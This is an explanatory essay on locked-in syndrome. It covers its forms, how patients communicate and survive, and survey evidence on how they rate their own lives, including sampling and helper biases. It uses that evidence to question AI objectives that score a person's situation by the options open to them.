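# Locked-in syndrome, the disability paradox and AI objectives that score people by their options

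## What is locked-in syndrome, and why does it matter for measuring how well a life goes?

Locked-in syndrome is a neurological condition in which a person is awake and aware but has lost speech and almost all voluntary movement. Most people with it can still blink and move their eyes up and down, and they use those movements to communicate. The American neurologists Fred Plum and Jerome Posner named the condition in 1966. It is rare. *Update on How to Approach a Patient with Locked-In Syndrome* (Voity, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) gives a 2021 count for Norway of 51 people, in a population of 5.5 million, whose syndrome had lasted more than six weeks. The count comes from the register of a single national unit, to which Norwegian hospitals must refer every case.

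Locked-in syndrome has become a test case outside neurology because it separates how much a person can do from how they judge their own life, which usually go together. Some AI researchers propose that AI systems should protect or widen people's options, and they score each person's situation by the range of outcomes that the person can bring about. A person who can only blink would score near the bottom, yet most locked-in people who have answered surveys report a good life.

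### Cause and forms

The usual cause of locked-in syndrome is a stroke in the brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord. A blocked basilar artery or a bleed damages the front of the pons, the brainstem's middle section. The fibres that carry commands from the brain to the limbs, face and throat run close together there, so an injury on both sides of the midline can cut nearly all of them. The injury usually spares the nerve cells that control vertical eye movement, which are higher up in the midbrain, and the cerebral hemispheres, on which thought depends. *Consciousness in the Locked-in Syndrome* (Gosseries, Bruno and colleagues, 2009) describes scans in which the grey matter of the hemispheres used about as much glucose as it does in healthy people. It also lists rarer causes, including head injury, tumours, inflammation of the brain and loss of the insulation around nerve fibres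 in the pons.

Neurologists classify locked-in syndrome by how much voluntary movement remains. In the classic form, the patient can only blink and move the eyes up and down. In the incomplete form, the patient keeps or regains some other voluntary movement, often of a finger, a toe or the head. In the total form, the patient cannot move even the eyes, so doctors need an electroencephalogram, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, to establish that the patient is conscious, according to the cohort study *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation*.

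Many patients progress from the classic form to the incomplete one. Gosseries and colleagues cite a study that followed 11 patients for between seven months and ten years. All of them regained some control of their fingers and toes, often enough control to work a switch. Gosseries and colleagues also report that, among 95 members of the French Association for Locked-in Syndrome (ALIS), 92 per cent had recovered a moderate or better range of head movement and 65 per cent could make a small movement with a finger, hand or arm. ALIS is the patients' organisation through which researchers have recruited the larger samples.

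The name therefore covers a wide range of people in the surveys, many of whom could move more than their eyes. Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) studied 65 ALIS members in *A survey on self-assessed well-being*. About half had recovered some speech, and 70 per cent had recovered some limb movement. In the 2007 sample used in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015), 47 people had the classic form and 19 the incomplete one, and 40 could get about on their own in an electric wheelchair.

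### Communication

Awareness is easy to miss in someone who cannot move. When León-Carrión and colleagues surveyed 44 ALIS members, they found that diagnosis came an average of 78 days after the brain injury, and several people had waited more than four years. A relative was the first to notice in 55 per cent of cases and the treating doctor in 23 per cent. Gosseries and colleagues retell the story of Philippe Vigand, who fell into a two-month coma in 1990, at the age of 32. His wife realised that he was blinking in reply to her but had trouble convincing his doctors. Then Vigand bit a speech therapist's finger during a test of his gag reflex, and grinned when the therapist yelled an insult at him. When the therapist asked him what two plus two made, he blinked four times.

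Once someone notices that the patient is conscious, the first step is a yes-no code, such as one blink for yes and two for no, or looking up for yes and down for no. To spell a word, a helper recites the alphabet, often starting with the most common letters, until the patient blinks at the right one, then starts again for the next letter. A practised helper guesses the word early, and the patient confirms or rejects the guess. Jean-Dominique Bauby, the editor-in-chief of the magazine *Elle*, dictated his memoir *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* this way, using one eyelid, before his death in 1997. Alternatively, the helper can hold up a board showing letters singly or in clusters, and the patient picks one by looking at it.

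Eye-trackers make the helper unnecessary for much of this. An infrared camera below a computer screen follows one eye, software works out where the person is looking, and a blink or a short pause on a key counts as a click. The person can then type, speak through a synthesiser, send e-mail and control devices around the house. Besides communicating faster, they can raise a subject themselves instead of only answering yes-no questions that other people think of. In Rousseau and colleagues' 2007 sample, 77 per cent communicated mainly by a yes-no code, and 58 per cent had a computer device.

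### Survival

The early death rate is high. Patterson and Grabois reviewed 139 cases, most of them from the published literature, and found that 76 per cent of patients with a vascular cause died, against 41 per cent of the rest. Of all the deaths, 87 per cent came in the first four months. (Rousseau and colleagues give 87 per cent as the early death rate itself, which looks like a misreading of the same statistic.)

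People who get through that period can live for decades. In *Impairment, activity, participation, life satisfaction, and survival in persons with locked-in syndrome* (2003), Doble and colleagues followed 29 Americans whose condition had stabilised, and estimated survival at 83 per cent after both five and ten years and 40 per cent after twenty. A group of 29 is too small to make the twenty-year figure precise, but by 2009 one ALIS member had lived with the syndrome for 29 years. Of 245 people in the ALIS database, 44 per cent lived at home and only 21 per cent in a hospital.

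### The slow route: ALS

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the most common form of motor neurone disease, gradually leads to a locked-in state. It destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles, so people lose the ability to move their limbs, speak and finally breathe. Those who accept a ventilator through an opening in the windpipe can live on, with their eyes as their last means of communication.

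In *Ethical challenges in treatment-goal transitions in invasively ventilated ALS*, Bublitz, Becker and colleagues (2026) describe how patients slowly lose the ability to communicate with their eyes, which doctors long believed ALS spared. Selections on the eye-tracker become laborious and then wrong. Eventually the eyes still move, but nobody can tell whether the patient is trying to communicate. They call this phase communicative ambiguity. One of their patients, a woman of 64, had left written instructions to stop the ventilator once she could no longer communicate with her eyes. When that time approached, some of her nurses interpreted a flickering of her eyes as a will to live.

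Hayashi, Mochizuki and colleagues (2016), in *Clinicopathological characteristics of patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, divide the decline in communication into five stages: full sentences, single words, yes-no answers only, uncertain yes-no answers, and no communication at all. Among 320 patients with autopsy-confirmed ALS, 11 had reached the last stage, on average about 70 months after their first symptoms. These patients lost vertical eye movement before horizontal, the opposite of the usual pattern after a brainstem stroke.

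Even at that point some communication may be possible. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* describes a single case in which researchers implanted two electrode arrays in the motor areas of a man's brain. He learned to change the firing rate of his own neurons using sounds that tracked it, and he used this skill to spell out what he needed, one letter at a time.

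ALS is also more likely to impair judgement. Bublitz and colleagues state that 35 to 45 per cent of patients develop mild to moderate cognitive impairment, and that 15 per cent eventually meet the criteria for frontotemporal dementia, a disease that alters behaviour and decision-making. Evidence from people with ALS should therefore be considered separately from evidence about stroke survivors.

### Two ways of scoring a person's situation

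An option-based measure scores a person's position in life from what they can do or bring about, such as walking to the shop, earning a wage or phoning a friend. An observer can work out this score without asking the person how things are going. The alternative is self-assessment, in which people rate their own life or well-being.

A score based on a person's options usually agrees with the person's own rating of their life. For example, a postman who breaks his ankle might be unable to work, drive or climb the stairs to his bedroom for eight weeks. His options shrink, and if a friend asks how his life is going, he will probably rate it lower than he would have before the injury. When the cast comes off and he goes back to work, both scores rise. Because such cases are common, either score can seem like a good substitute for the other.

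Health researchers often do something close to that when they measure "quality of life", a broad term for how well a person's life is going. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, sort the instruments into health-related questionnaires, global instruments, and tools for assessing psychological states such as depression and anxiety. Health-related questionnaires cover a fixed set of topics. The most common in this field, the SF-36, has eight, including physical functioning, on which a paralysed person must score low whatever they think of their life. Global instruments let respondents decide how much each part of their life matters. They measure something close to subjective well-being, which is how good a person's life is as that person feels and judges it. A "quality of life" score can therefore be a self-assessment,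 a partial count of options, or a blend, and two studies that use the phrase may have measured different things.

### The ACSA scale

The Anamnestic Comparative Self-Assessment (ACSA) is the measure of overall quality of life that researchers have used most with locked-in people. "Anamnestic" means drawn from memory. Respondents recall the worst and best periods of their lives, then rate their present life on a scale from −5 (the worst period) to +5 (the best). Both Bruno and colleagues and Rousseau and colleagues defined +5 as the best period before the syndrome began. A rating of +3 therefore means that the person considers life with the syndrome much closer to the best time they knew while still able to walk and talk than to the worst period of their life. Bruno and colleagues counted ratings of zero and above as happy and those below zero as unhappy.

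People with a severe illness often rate their lives against those of other patients, or silently add "given the circumstances". Bruno and colleagues chose ACSA because its anchors come from the respondent's own past, which makes such answers less likely. However, one person's +3 need not equal another's, since each person measures from their own extremes. The scale has no items on walking, speech or independence, so these affect the rating only as far as the respondent thinks they matter.

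### Why locked-in syndrome pulls the two scores apart

Many conditions that take away a person's ability to act, such as coma and advanced dementia, also take away the ability to give a considered answer. But a brainstem stroke can remove nearly all ability to act and still leave the person able to understand a question, think about it and reply.

Answering ACSA takes very little movement. It has eleven whole-number ratings, and four yes-no questions ("Is it above zero?", "Is it above three?" and so on) are always enough to identify one of them, so someone who can only blink can give any answer that anyone else could. Meanwhile, any measure of what that person can do unaided falls towards its minimum. The two scores can therefore diverge, and in most of the survey answers they do. This is an extreme case of the disability paradox, in which many people with serious disabilities report a good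 quality of life when outsiders expect a poor one.

Locked-in patients' ratings of their own lives would be less reliable if the stroke had impaired their judgement. Gosseries and colleagues found that most case reports showed no significant cognitive impairment a year or more after the stroke, but noted that nobody had yet studied the matter systematically. Voity and colleagues, who could draw on later work, are more cautious. In the studies they reviewed, patients recovered reading, spoken comprehension and short-term memory, but many still had trouble with complex sentences, mental arithmetic, problem solving and impulse control. Some of these deficits may come from damage beyond the pons, and others from isolation and depression. They are a reason to distrust answers to long, complicated questionnaires, but much less reason to doubt that a person can compare the present with the best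 and worst times of their own life. Bruno and colleagues hold that locked-in patients are competent to decide whether to continue life-sustaining treatment, which is a harder judgement than rating their lives from −5 to +5.

The gap between people's options and how they rate their own lives is widest in the classic form of locked-in syndrome. People with the incomplete form have regained some options, so an option-based measure would rate them higher, by an amount that depends on what the assessor counts. People with the total form can do nothing, and without an implant they cannot tell anyone how their life is going. All the ratings researchers have collected come from people who could still signal an answer.

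## What do people with locked-in syndrome say about their lives, and do those who can do more say better things?

Most locked-in people who have answered surveys rate their present life at or above zero, the midpoint of the ACSA scale. A sizeable minority put it close to the bottom. All the samples are small, and the largest survey of life ratings has 65 usable answers. The two best-known surveys recruited members of the same French association, ALIS, within about a year of each other.

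### The 2008 survey of ALIS members

In January 2008 Bruno and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 168 locked-in members of ALIS, to fill in with a helper. Ninety-one replied, but 21 of them gave no ACSA rating and five left out another part, so the analysis covers 65 people, or 39 per cent of those invited. All 65 had had a brainstem stroke more than a year before, and half had lived with the syndrome for eight years or more.

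Forty-seven of the 65 (72 per cent) rated their lives at zero or higher and were counted as happy. Their median rating was +3, and the median of the other 18 was −4. So at least 24 people put their life at +3 or better, and at least nine put it at −4 or −5, close to the worst time they had ever known. The 65 were not a random sample of locked-in people, and Bruno and colleagues warn that the members who never replied may have been the worst off. If they had been a random sample, the true share of happy people would probably lie between 60 and 82 per cent.

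The same people also reported how far they had returned to a normal life, on an 11-question index that covers getting about, recreation, social life and family roles. Restrictions were severe for 51 per cent and mild to moderate for the rest. Only 21 per cent spent most of the day on activities they thought important. Still, 82 per cent were comfortable with their personal relationships, and only 12 per cent were dissatisfied with their recreation. Even if all 18 unhappy people were severely restricted, about 15 of the happy ones must have been too.

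In this sample, 70 per cent had regained some limb movement. Yoshiki and colleagues report that 45 per cent had no speech, 19 per cent could say words and 36 per cent could speak in sentences. Someone who can speak in sentences can argue with a doctor or phone a daughter without special equipment or a helper. The 72 per cent who were happy therefore came from a group of people with a wide range of abilities, and the share might be lower among people who can move only their eyes.

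### The 2007 and 2013 surveys

Rousseau and colleagues sent questionnaires to 197 ALIS members in 2007 and got 67 back. They left out anyone who had regained a great deal of movement. Forty-six people gave an ACSA rating. The median was 1.5, and the middle half of the ratings ran from −3 to +3. At least a quarter of the 46 therefore rated their lives at −3 or lower, a somewhat worse result than Bruno and colleagues got.

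In 2013 Rousseau and colleagues sent the same questionnaire to the 67 people who had answered the first time. Thirty-nine replied, and their median rating was 3.0. The two medians come from partly different people, so the increase doesn't show that well-being doubled. Only 30 people gave a rating in both years. Of those, 11 rated their life higher in 2013 than in 2007, ten gave the same rating and nine rated it lower, and the overall change was not statistically significant. Ratings mostly held steady over the six years, in a group that had already been locked in for a median of seven years at the start.

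The two French studies probably share many respondents, so they probably don't confirm each other independently. Neither paper reports how many people answered both. Both teams worked with ALIS, and Véronique Blandin of ALIS co-wrote Rousseau's paper and is thanked in Bruno's. Both used ACSA and the same 11-question index, with the same four answer options in place of the usual sliding scale.

The association's newsletters are consistent with this. The issue after no. 16 (October 2006) probably dates from 2007. It reports that Marie-Aurélie Bruno and a colleague presented the annual ALIS questionnaire, which dealt with quality of life that year. Two issues later, the newsletter reports that Jan Bernheim, Bruno's co-author, presented the results of a quality-of-life study run jointly with the association.

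By a rough calculation, about 31 of Bruno's 91 respondents would have answered both surveys if everyone Bruno and colleagues invited was also on Rousseau's mailing list and answering one survey had no bearing on answering the other. The real number may be higher, because people who fill in one questionnaire are more likely to fill in the next. The two sets of ratings should therefore not be treated as coming from 111 separate people.

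### Resuscitation, euthanasia and suicidal thoughts

The two French studies seem to contradict each other on resuscitation. Bruno and colleagues found that 58 per cent did not want doctors to resuscitate them, which leaves 42 per cent in favour, while Rousseau and colleagues found that 67 per cent were in favour. Chance would rarely produce a gap that wide between two groups of about 65, and would do so even less often if many of the same people took part in both studies.

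The most likely explanation is that the questions differed. Bruno and colleagues asked specifically about cardiac arrest. Rousseau and colleagues say they asked about the wish to be "reanimated" if needed, and the French word *réanimation* covers intensive care in general as well as restarting a heart. A person might want a ventilator during a bout of pneumonia and still refuse chest compressions. Confirming this explanation would require asking the same people both questions. Opinions also changed over time, so any single percentage is uncertain. Of 23 people who wanted resuscitation in 2007, only 15 still wanted it in 2013.

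Bruno and colleagues also split the answers by happiness. Half of the happy respondents wanted resuscitation, against 14 per cent of the unhappy ones. The p-value for this difference was 0.011, which means that a gap so large would turn up in about one sample in a hundred if the two groups did not really differ. (By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.)

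Half of the happy group would refuse resuscitation, which Bruno and colleagues concede "complicates the interpretation of their statement of happiness". Some of them may have been less happy than they said. But a person can also value the life they have and not want to risk waking from a cardiac arrest with more brain damage. The survey had no comparison group of people without the syndrome, so we can't tell whether 50 per cent is unusual.

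Few people wished for euthanasia. Four of the 59 who answered Bruno's question about it (7 per cent) did at the time, as did two people in Rousseau's 2007 survey. By 2013 only one of those two had answered again, and that person no longer wished for it. In Bruno's survey, far more people (53 per cent) had considered euthanasia, while 24 per cent had suicidal thoughts occasionally and 8 per cent had them often. Rousseau and colleagues found suicidal thoughts in 27 per cent.

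Yoshiki and colleagues' review of 13 studies gives a much wider range, with thoughts of suicide and euthanasia in 27 to 68 per cent of patients. The upper figure seems to be a mistake, because their table lists 68 per cent as the share of Bruno's respondents who *never* had suicidal thoughts. The range should use 32 per cent instead.

French law did not allow euthanasia when these surveys took place, so no one could legally have acted on a respondent's wish for it. Belgian law did, and in a Belgian study by Snoeys and colleagues (2013), which Yoshiki and colleagues include, two of eight locked-in people currently wished for euthanasia and two more had done so in the past. Eight people are too few to show that the law made a difference. The American follow-up by Doble and colleagues is of little help here, because only one of its 12 telephone interviews was with a patient and the rest were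 with carers.

### Evidence from people with ALS

*An observational study on quality of life and preferences to sustain life* (Kuzma-Kozakiewicz, Andersen and colleagues, 2019) describes interviews with 19 people in Poland who were locked in because of ALS. The team contacted 103 families through a patient organisation, heard back from 25, and visited the 19 at home in December 2016 and January 2017. Most answered by typing with an eye-tracker or by blinking. Each interview took three to four hours, with rests.

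Their median ACSA rating was 1. Eleven people rated their life above zero and eight (42 per cent) below it, compared with 28 per cent below zero in Bruno's survey. The same 19 people looked much happier on a second instrument, the SEIQoL, where 17 scored above 50 out of 100. On the SEIQoL, respondents name the five areas of life that matter most to them, say how much each one counts, and rate how satisfied they are with it. The two results need not conflict, because a person can leave walking or work out of the SEIQoL, while everyone who takes the ACSA compares their life now with their memory of their best years. Researchers call a change in a person's standards or priorities response shift.

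Five of the 19 had clinically relevant depression, and two had a clinically significant wish for an earlier death. All 19 would choose their current life-sustaining treatment again, which for 17 of them was a feeding tube and a ventilator connected through the windpipe. They included 12 people who had been put on the ventilator in an emergency, seven of whom had received no information about it beforehand. Polish law gave them no way to stop the treatment, which may have affected their answers.

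Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues also asked the carers, mostly partners, to guess how the patients would answer. The carers overestimated the patients' depression (p = 0.004). They guessed lower ACSA ratings than the patients gave, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.20). The researchers nevertheless wrote in their abstract that carers "significantly underestimated" patients' well-being.

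### The smaller studies

Yoshiki and colleagues found 13 studies of psychological well-being in locked-in people, published between 2003 and 2019. The studies used 17 different questionnaires and tests, which makes their results hard to combine. Yoshiki and colleagues classed a result as "reasonable" if locked-in people did about as well as a comparison group or a published reference score, and most results qualified. For ACSA, however, the reference score is zero, so a group's result can count as reasonable even when many of its members are unhappy, as happened with the Polish group.

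Scores on the other measures were mixed. In a German study of 11 people with ALS, Linse and colleagues (2017) found a mean of 63.6 on the WHO-5, a short well-being questionnaire, which is above the reference score of 60. Two of the studies in the review found borderline or moderate depression using the Beck Depression Inventory, which can overstate depression in people who have lost physical function. The worst scores came from the EQ-5D, a health questionnaire on which a negative value stands for a condition worse than death. In *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden*, Svernling and colleagues found that three of the four people who answered it scored below zero, which they attributed to the weight it gives to physical function.

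Popular accounts tend to be more positive than this evidence supports. Undark's *Locked-in Syndrome and the Misplaced Presumption of Misery* (2022) correctly reports that up to a third of patients say they are very unhappy, but it also states that most locked-in people score as high on well-being as people without the condition. Some studies support that claim, including two in which SF-36 scores nearly matched those of a control group or the general population. But neither of the large French surveys included a healthy comparison group.

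Recent research has added little to the ratings, and the newest ACSA ratings described here are the Polish ones from the winter of 2016–17. *Locked‐in syndrome* (Hordila, García‐Bravo and colleagues, 2024) records the life history of a 54-year-old Spanish man and includes an interview with his wife. It describes one life in detail but has no figures to compare with the surveys.

### Do people who can do more rate their lives higher?

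Researchers found no significant link between most measures of physical condition and how locked-in people rate their lives. If ratings depended largely on how much people can do, those who can move more should give higher ratings. Rousseau and colleagues found no significant difference between people with the classic form of the syndrome and those with the incomplete form, who can move more. Feeding tubes, breathing tubes and chronic pain made no significant difference either. Over the six years of the study, 11 of the 39 people followed up got physically worse, meaning they needed a new tube or catheter or developed chronic pain. Their mean rating in 2013 was 0.8, against 1.6 for the others, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.436).

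Bruno and colleagues likewise do not list limb movement among the factors associated with happiness. Their happy and unhappy groups also did not differ in income, education, or whether they lived at home or with a partner. In the Polish study, the people with the least physical function gave, if anything, more positive ratings. Five of the 19 people scored zero on a 48-point scale of physical function, and all five rated their lives positively. Five people picked at random from the 19 would all have positive ratings only about one time in 25. However, Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues warn that the group was too small, and too similar in physical function, for reliable statistics.

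Speech is the clearest exception. In Bruno's survey, people who had recovered some speech were more likely to be happy, even after adjusting for anxiety and time since the stroke (p = 0.013). Speech recovery is also a fairly objective fact about a person, which makes this better evidence than the survey's finding that unhappy people were more often dissatisfied with their mobility in the community and their recreation. People reported their unhappiness and dissatisfaction on the same questionnaire, and someone who feels miserable may rate their outings poorly along with everything else.

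Rousseau and colleagues examined communication and mobility more directly. The table gives the median 2013 ACSA ratings for people with and without each feature, in the comparisons that came closest to showing a difference.

| Feature (year recorded) | Median with it | Median without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on a yes-no code (2007) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.023 |
| Relied on a yes-no code (2013) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.021 |
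| Got about alone in an electric wheelchair (2007) | 3.0 | −0.5 | 0.065 |
| Used an electronic communication device (2013) | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0.123 |
| Permanent urinary catheter (2007) | −2.0 | 3.0 | 0.119 |
| Suicidal thoughts (2013) | 0 | 3.0 | 0.008 |

People who relied on a yes-no code gave lower ratings than those who did not, which fits the result for speech. But the median among yes-no users was still +2, so most of them rated their lives above the midpoint.

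The finding is also less secure than its p-values suggest. Rousseau and colleagues tested more than twenty variables, and with that many tests about one will fall below 0.05 by chance. The two yes-no rows are not independent confirmations, because they describe mostly the same people six years apart. When Rousseau and colleagues analysed several variables together, the link with the yes-no code was no longer significant. In the 2013 data, only suicidal thoughts remained significant (p = 0.006). But suicidal thoughts are nearly a measure of unhappiness, so including them could hide a real effect of communication.

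In the row on electronic devices, people who used a device gave lower ratings than people who did not, which is evidence against the idea that technology by itself raises well-being. The difference was not significant, and it may only mean that people who could speak did not need a device. The review's strongest evidence for communication aids is an Italian study by Corallo and colleagues (2017), in which 15 people began using a communication tool about a month after their stroke. Three months later, their anxiety, depression and SF-36 scores had all improved. However, all 15 had the tool, so the study cannot separate its effect from that of recovery and time.

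Pain is a likely cause of unhappiness that these comparisons may miss. The people Bruno and colleagues excluded for missing answers reported more pain than those they kept (p = 0.009), so people in the worst pain were under-represented. For *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome* (2022), Bonin, Delsemme and colleagues emailed 300 ALIS members and got 51 usable replies. Twenty-five respondents had been in pain during the previous two weeks, with a median intensity of 6 out of 10, and for 23 of them the pain had lasted more than three months. About half of those in pain had not told anyone. Bonin and colleagues suggest that spelling out a complaint letter by letter takes too much concentration when someone is in pain. If so, being able to communicate easily matters partly because it helps people get treatment.

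### Anxiety and time

Anxiety was associated with unhappiness in Bruno's survey (p = 0.032), in which 54 per cent of respondents had moderate anxiety and 13 per cent extreme anxiety. Rousseau and colleagues found no link between mood disorders and ratings, although 55 per cent of their 2007 group had anxiety or a mood disorder. Doctors can treat anxiety without giving the patient any new ability to move, and Bruno and colleagues recommend treating it more vigorously.

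In Bruno's survey, the longer people had been locked in, the more likely they were to be happy, and this was the strongest link with happiness that the survey found (p = 0.007). Recovering speech over the years cannot be the whole reason, because the analysis already took speech into account. Linse and colleagues found the same pattern, Rousseau and colleagues found a weak one that was not significant (correlation 0.26, p = 0.110), and Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues found none.

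Bruno and colleagues offer two explanations. People may adapt over the years, or unhappy people may die sooner, so that surveys reach mostly happier ones. Only two of Rousseau's 67 participants died in the six years between questionnaires, so deaths can't have changed that group much. Deaths could have mattered more in the first year or two after the stroke, before anyone surveyed these people.

All the factors Bruno and colleagues measured, including speech, anxiety and time, together explained only 38 per cent of the variance in well-being. A guess at someone's rating based on all those factors would still be almost four-fifths as far off, on average, as a guess made without them. Some of the remaining variance is noise in the ratings, and some is probably personality, which the survey did not measure. Kuzma-Kozakiewicz and colleagues cite earlier research on ALS in which inner resources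 for coping may account for more than 60 per cent of the variation.

### How much can such small samples show?

A non-significant result in a sample this small is weak evidence that there is no difference. The wheelchair row in the table is the best example. People who could get about on their own in an electric wheelchair had a median 3.5 points higher than people who could not, about a third of the ACSA scale. The difference was still not significant at the usual threshold, partly because only ten of the people followed up lacked such a wheelchair in 2007. Rousseau and colleagues acknowledge that their study may have missed real associations.

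The estimate for physical decline is also imprecise. The gap of 0.8 points between people who got worse and people who did not is compatible with a true loss of nearly three points, and also with a small gain. For limb movement in Bruno's survey, suppose that 75 per cent of happy people and 55 per cent of unhappy people could move a limb. With 47 happy people and 18 unhappy people, a survey would detect that difference only about one time in three. Rousseau and colleagues had 39 people, but would have needed about 114 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation as weak as the one they found with time since onset.

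Another reason to expect weak links within these groups is that everyone in them has lost most of their ability to act. They differ much less from one another in ability than they do from healthy people, so even a strong effect of ability on well-being would be hard to see. These surveys can therefore show that regaining a finger movement does little for a locked-in person's rating, or that regaining speech does more, without showing how much the stroke itself reduced their well-being.

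Comparisons with other patients bear more directly on that loss, though ACSA is poorly suited to them because each person sets their own anchors. Rousseau and colleagues place locked-in people below patients with whiplash injuries, but above people with facial prostheses and people newly diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease. In 2019, Bernheim, who helped design the ACSA scale, reported ratings from about 2,500 patients with many conditions. According to Yoshiki and colleagues, locked-in people were one of the main groups with poor results.

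## How far can these answers be trusted?

Some doubts about the surveys would remain even with a larger sample. The people who answered may differ from those who did not, and the helpers they answered through could have influenced their answers. People with total locked-in syndrome could not answer at all.

### Who is missing

Bruno and colleagues invited only members of ALIS. If locked-in syndrome was as common in France in 2008 as the Norwegian register found it in Norway in 2021, about 600 people in France had it, and the 168 people invited were little more than a quarter of them. Bruno and colleagues point out that membership suggests a stable condition and perhaps some social life. Somebody also has to hear of the association and sign up, which is less likely for a patient in a long-stay ward with no family. The members are therefore probably happier than locked-in people in general.

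Another 77 people (46 per cent of those invited) never replied. Bruno warned that they may have been the worst off, which is plausible. Someone who cannot hold a pen needs a helper with time to spare to reply, and a person without that help probably has a harder life in other ways. But people also skip questionnaires for ordinary reasons. When Rousseau and colleagues repeated their survey after six years, 26 people who had answered the first time were still alive but did not answer again.

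Bruno and colleagues excluded 26 people whose replies were incomplete. They were in more pain and less educated than the 65 people in the analysis. Other research links both pain and less education to lower satisfaction, so excluding these people probably raised the share who said they were happy. The two groups did not differ detectably in age, years since the stroke, income, living at home, or recovery of speech or movement, although a comparison of 26 people with 65 would miss moderate differences.

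Deaths are harder to interpret. Many patients die in the first months, some of them after doctors and families decide to stop treatment. Yoshiki and colleagues cite a Dutch study that found classic locked-in syndrome in only 0.7 per 10,000 people in nursing homes. Its researchers thought end-of-life decisions might have lowered that figure. People with ALS make the choice before they are completely paralyzed, and most refuse artificial ventilation when their breathing fails, according to Birbaumer's *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!* (2024). Those who accept it probably expect more from life on a ventilator than those who refuse.

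These deaths could make the survey a misleading forecast for new patients, though they do not bias an estimate of how living locked-in people rate their lives. Bruno and colleagues use the survey as a forecast when they recommend telling new patients that they have a considerable chance of regaining a happy life. If patients who would have stayed unhappy died or refused treatment more often than others, the survey overstates that chance. The effect may be smaller in France, where the law did not allow euthanasia, than in the Netherlands.

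### How much could the missing answers change the result?

Bruno's numbers limit how far missing answers could have inflated the share of happy people. Forty-seven people counted as happy, 72 per cent of those included. If all 26 excluded people were unhappy, the share would fall to 52 per cent, still a majority. If the 77 who never replied were all unhappy as well, it would fall to 28 per cent.

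| Assumption | Happy people | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing people resemble those analysed | 47 of 65 | 72% |
| All 26 excluded people were unhappy | 47 of 91 | 52% |
| All 103 missing people were unhappy | 47 of 168 | 28% |
| Happy members were twice as likely to give full answers | about 95 of 168 | 57% |
| All 103 missing people were happy | 150 of 168 | 89% |

The 52 per cent figure understates happiness among the 26. Speech recovery and time spent locked in were two of the three factors that predicted happiness in the survey, and the 26 were about the same as the people in the analysis on both. Five of the 26 did rate their lives, so a low rating can't be the reason those five forms were incomplete.

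The 28 per cent figure requires a stranger pattern of replies, in which every happy member who received the letter answered it in full but only 15 per cent of the unhappy members did. Yet unhappy people clearly could and did reply, including at least nine who rated their lives at or next to the worst they had ever known.

Happy members would have to be about 2.6 times as likely as unhappy ones to give full answers for there to be no happy majority among the 168. That is possible, but the gap is large. The best guess seems to be that the true share of happy members is between a half and two-thirds. The range is wider for Rousseau's survey, in which only 46 of the 197 people contacted gave a rating.

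Even if all the missing answers had been below zero, 47 of the 168 people still rated their lives at zero or above. The missing answers make it uncertain how common such ratings are, but anyone using a measure that scores a life with very few options as necessarily bad has to explain those 47.

One bias probably makes the answers look worse than the truth. Bruno and colleagues cite research in which people with paraplegia remembered their past as happier than a comparison group remembered theirs (the nostalgia effect). If locked-in people do the same, the best period they remember becomes an unrealistically high +5, and their present life looks worse beside it. Bruno and colleagues still think most of the biases in their survey made the results look better than the truth.

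### Answering through a carer

All of these calculations treat the 65 ratings as accurate. But the respondents needed someone else to fill in the form, often a person they relied on for everything else. A man whose wife has nursed him for eight years may not want to tell her, by blinking, that his rating is "minus four". Psychologists use the term "social desirability" for the tendency to give answers that others will approve of. Bruno and colleagues asked in writing that helpers not influence the answers, but they describe no check on whether helpers did.

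A helper could also record their own opinion instead of the patient's. That would probably lower the ratings, if anything, since carers' guesses tend to be somewhat gloomier than patients' own answers, as in the Polish study. A patient's reluctance to upset a carer would have the opposite effect.

Many of Bruno's respondents reported unhappiness or thoughts of euthanasia on the same form, which is some evidence that helpers did not suppress bad news. In Linse's German study, all 11 people with ALS answered through an eye-tracker, so no helper had to read their signals, and their average well-being was slightly above the reference score. This is reassuring about helpers' influence, but ten of the 11 lived at home with nursing care around the clock, so they were probably better supported than most.

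### The Rom Houben case

In the worst case, someone other than the patient is answering. Rom Houben, a Belgian man, spent 23 years with a diagnosis of coma or vegetative state after a car accident. In 2006 Steven Laureys, the corresponding author of Bruno's survey, used brain imaging and concluded that Houben was conscious. The German magazine *Der Spiegel* published the story in November 2009, and news outlets around the world repeated the fluent sentences he seemed to be typing.

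Houben typed with a helper supporting his hand, and a video showed the hand moving quickly over the keys while his eyes appeared to be closed. This technique, facilitated communication, has a long record of producing messages that come from the helper, who may not realise it. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry and other professional bodies call it discredited.

Laureys at first said he had verified the messages by showing Houben objects while the helper was out of the room. He then ran a stricter test with a different helper, showing Houben 15 objects over several weeks. Houben could not identify any of them through the helper, and Laureys concluded that the earlier messages had not come from Houben. This means nobody had learned anything from Houben about his life, though it does not show that he was unconscious.

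The codes that locked-in people use are much safer, because the patient makes the movement and anyone in the room can watch for it. The helper doesn't need to touch the patient to see a blink at the letter *m*. Errors are still possible when a movement is faint or a helper guesses the rest of a word, but a rating from −5 to +5 leaves less room for invention than a sentence does. A helper would also find it hard to misreport the answers of someone who had recovered some speech. Researchers could remove most of the remaining doubt with the test that Laureys used, by telling the patient something while the helper is away and then asking the helper to find out what it was.

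### Total locked-in syndrome

No survey covers people with the total form. Séguin, Maby and colleagues (2024), in *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI*, note that the condition makes it impossible even to detect consciousness. (A BCI, or brain-computer interface, turns brain activity directly into commands for a computer.) Public accounts sometimes obscure this limit. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study published in BMJ Open* (2011) introduced Bruno's respondents as people who "cannot move any part of their body", but nobody in that condition could have answered the questionnaire.

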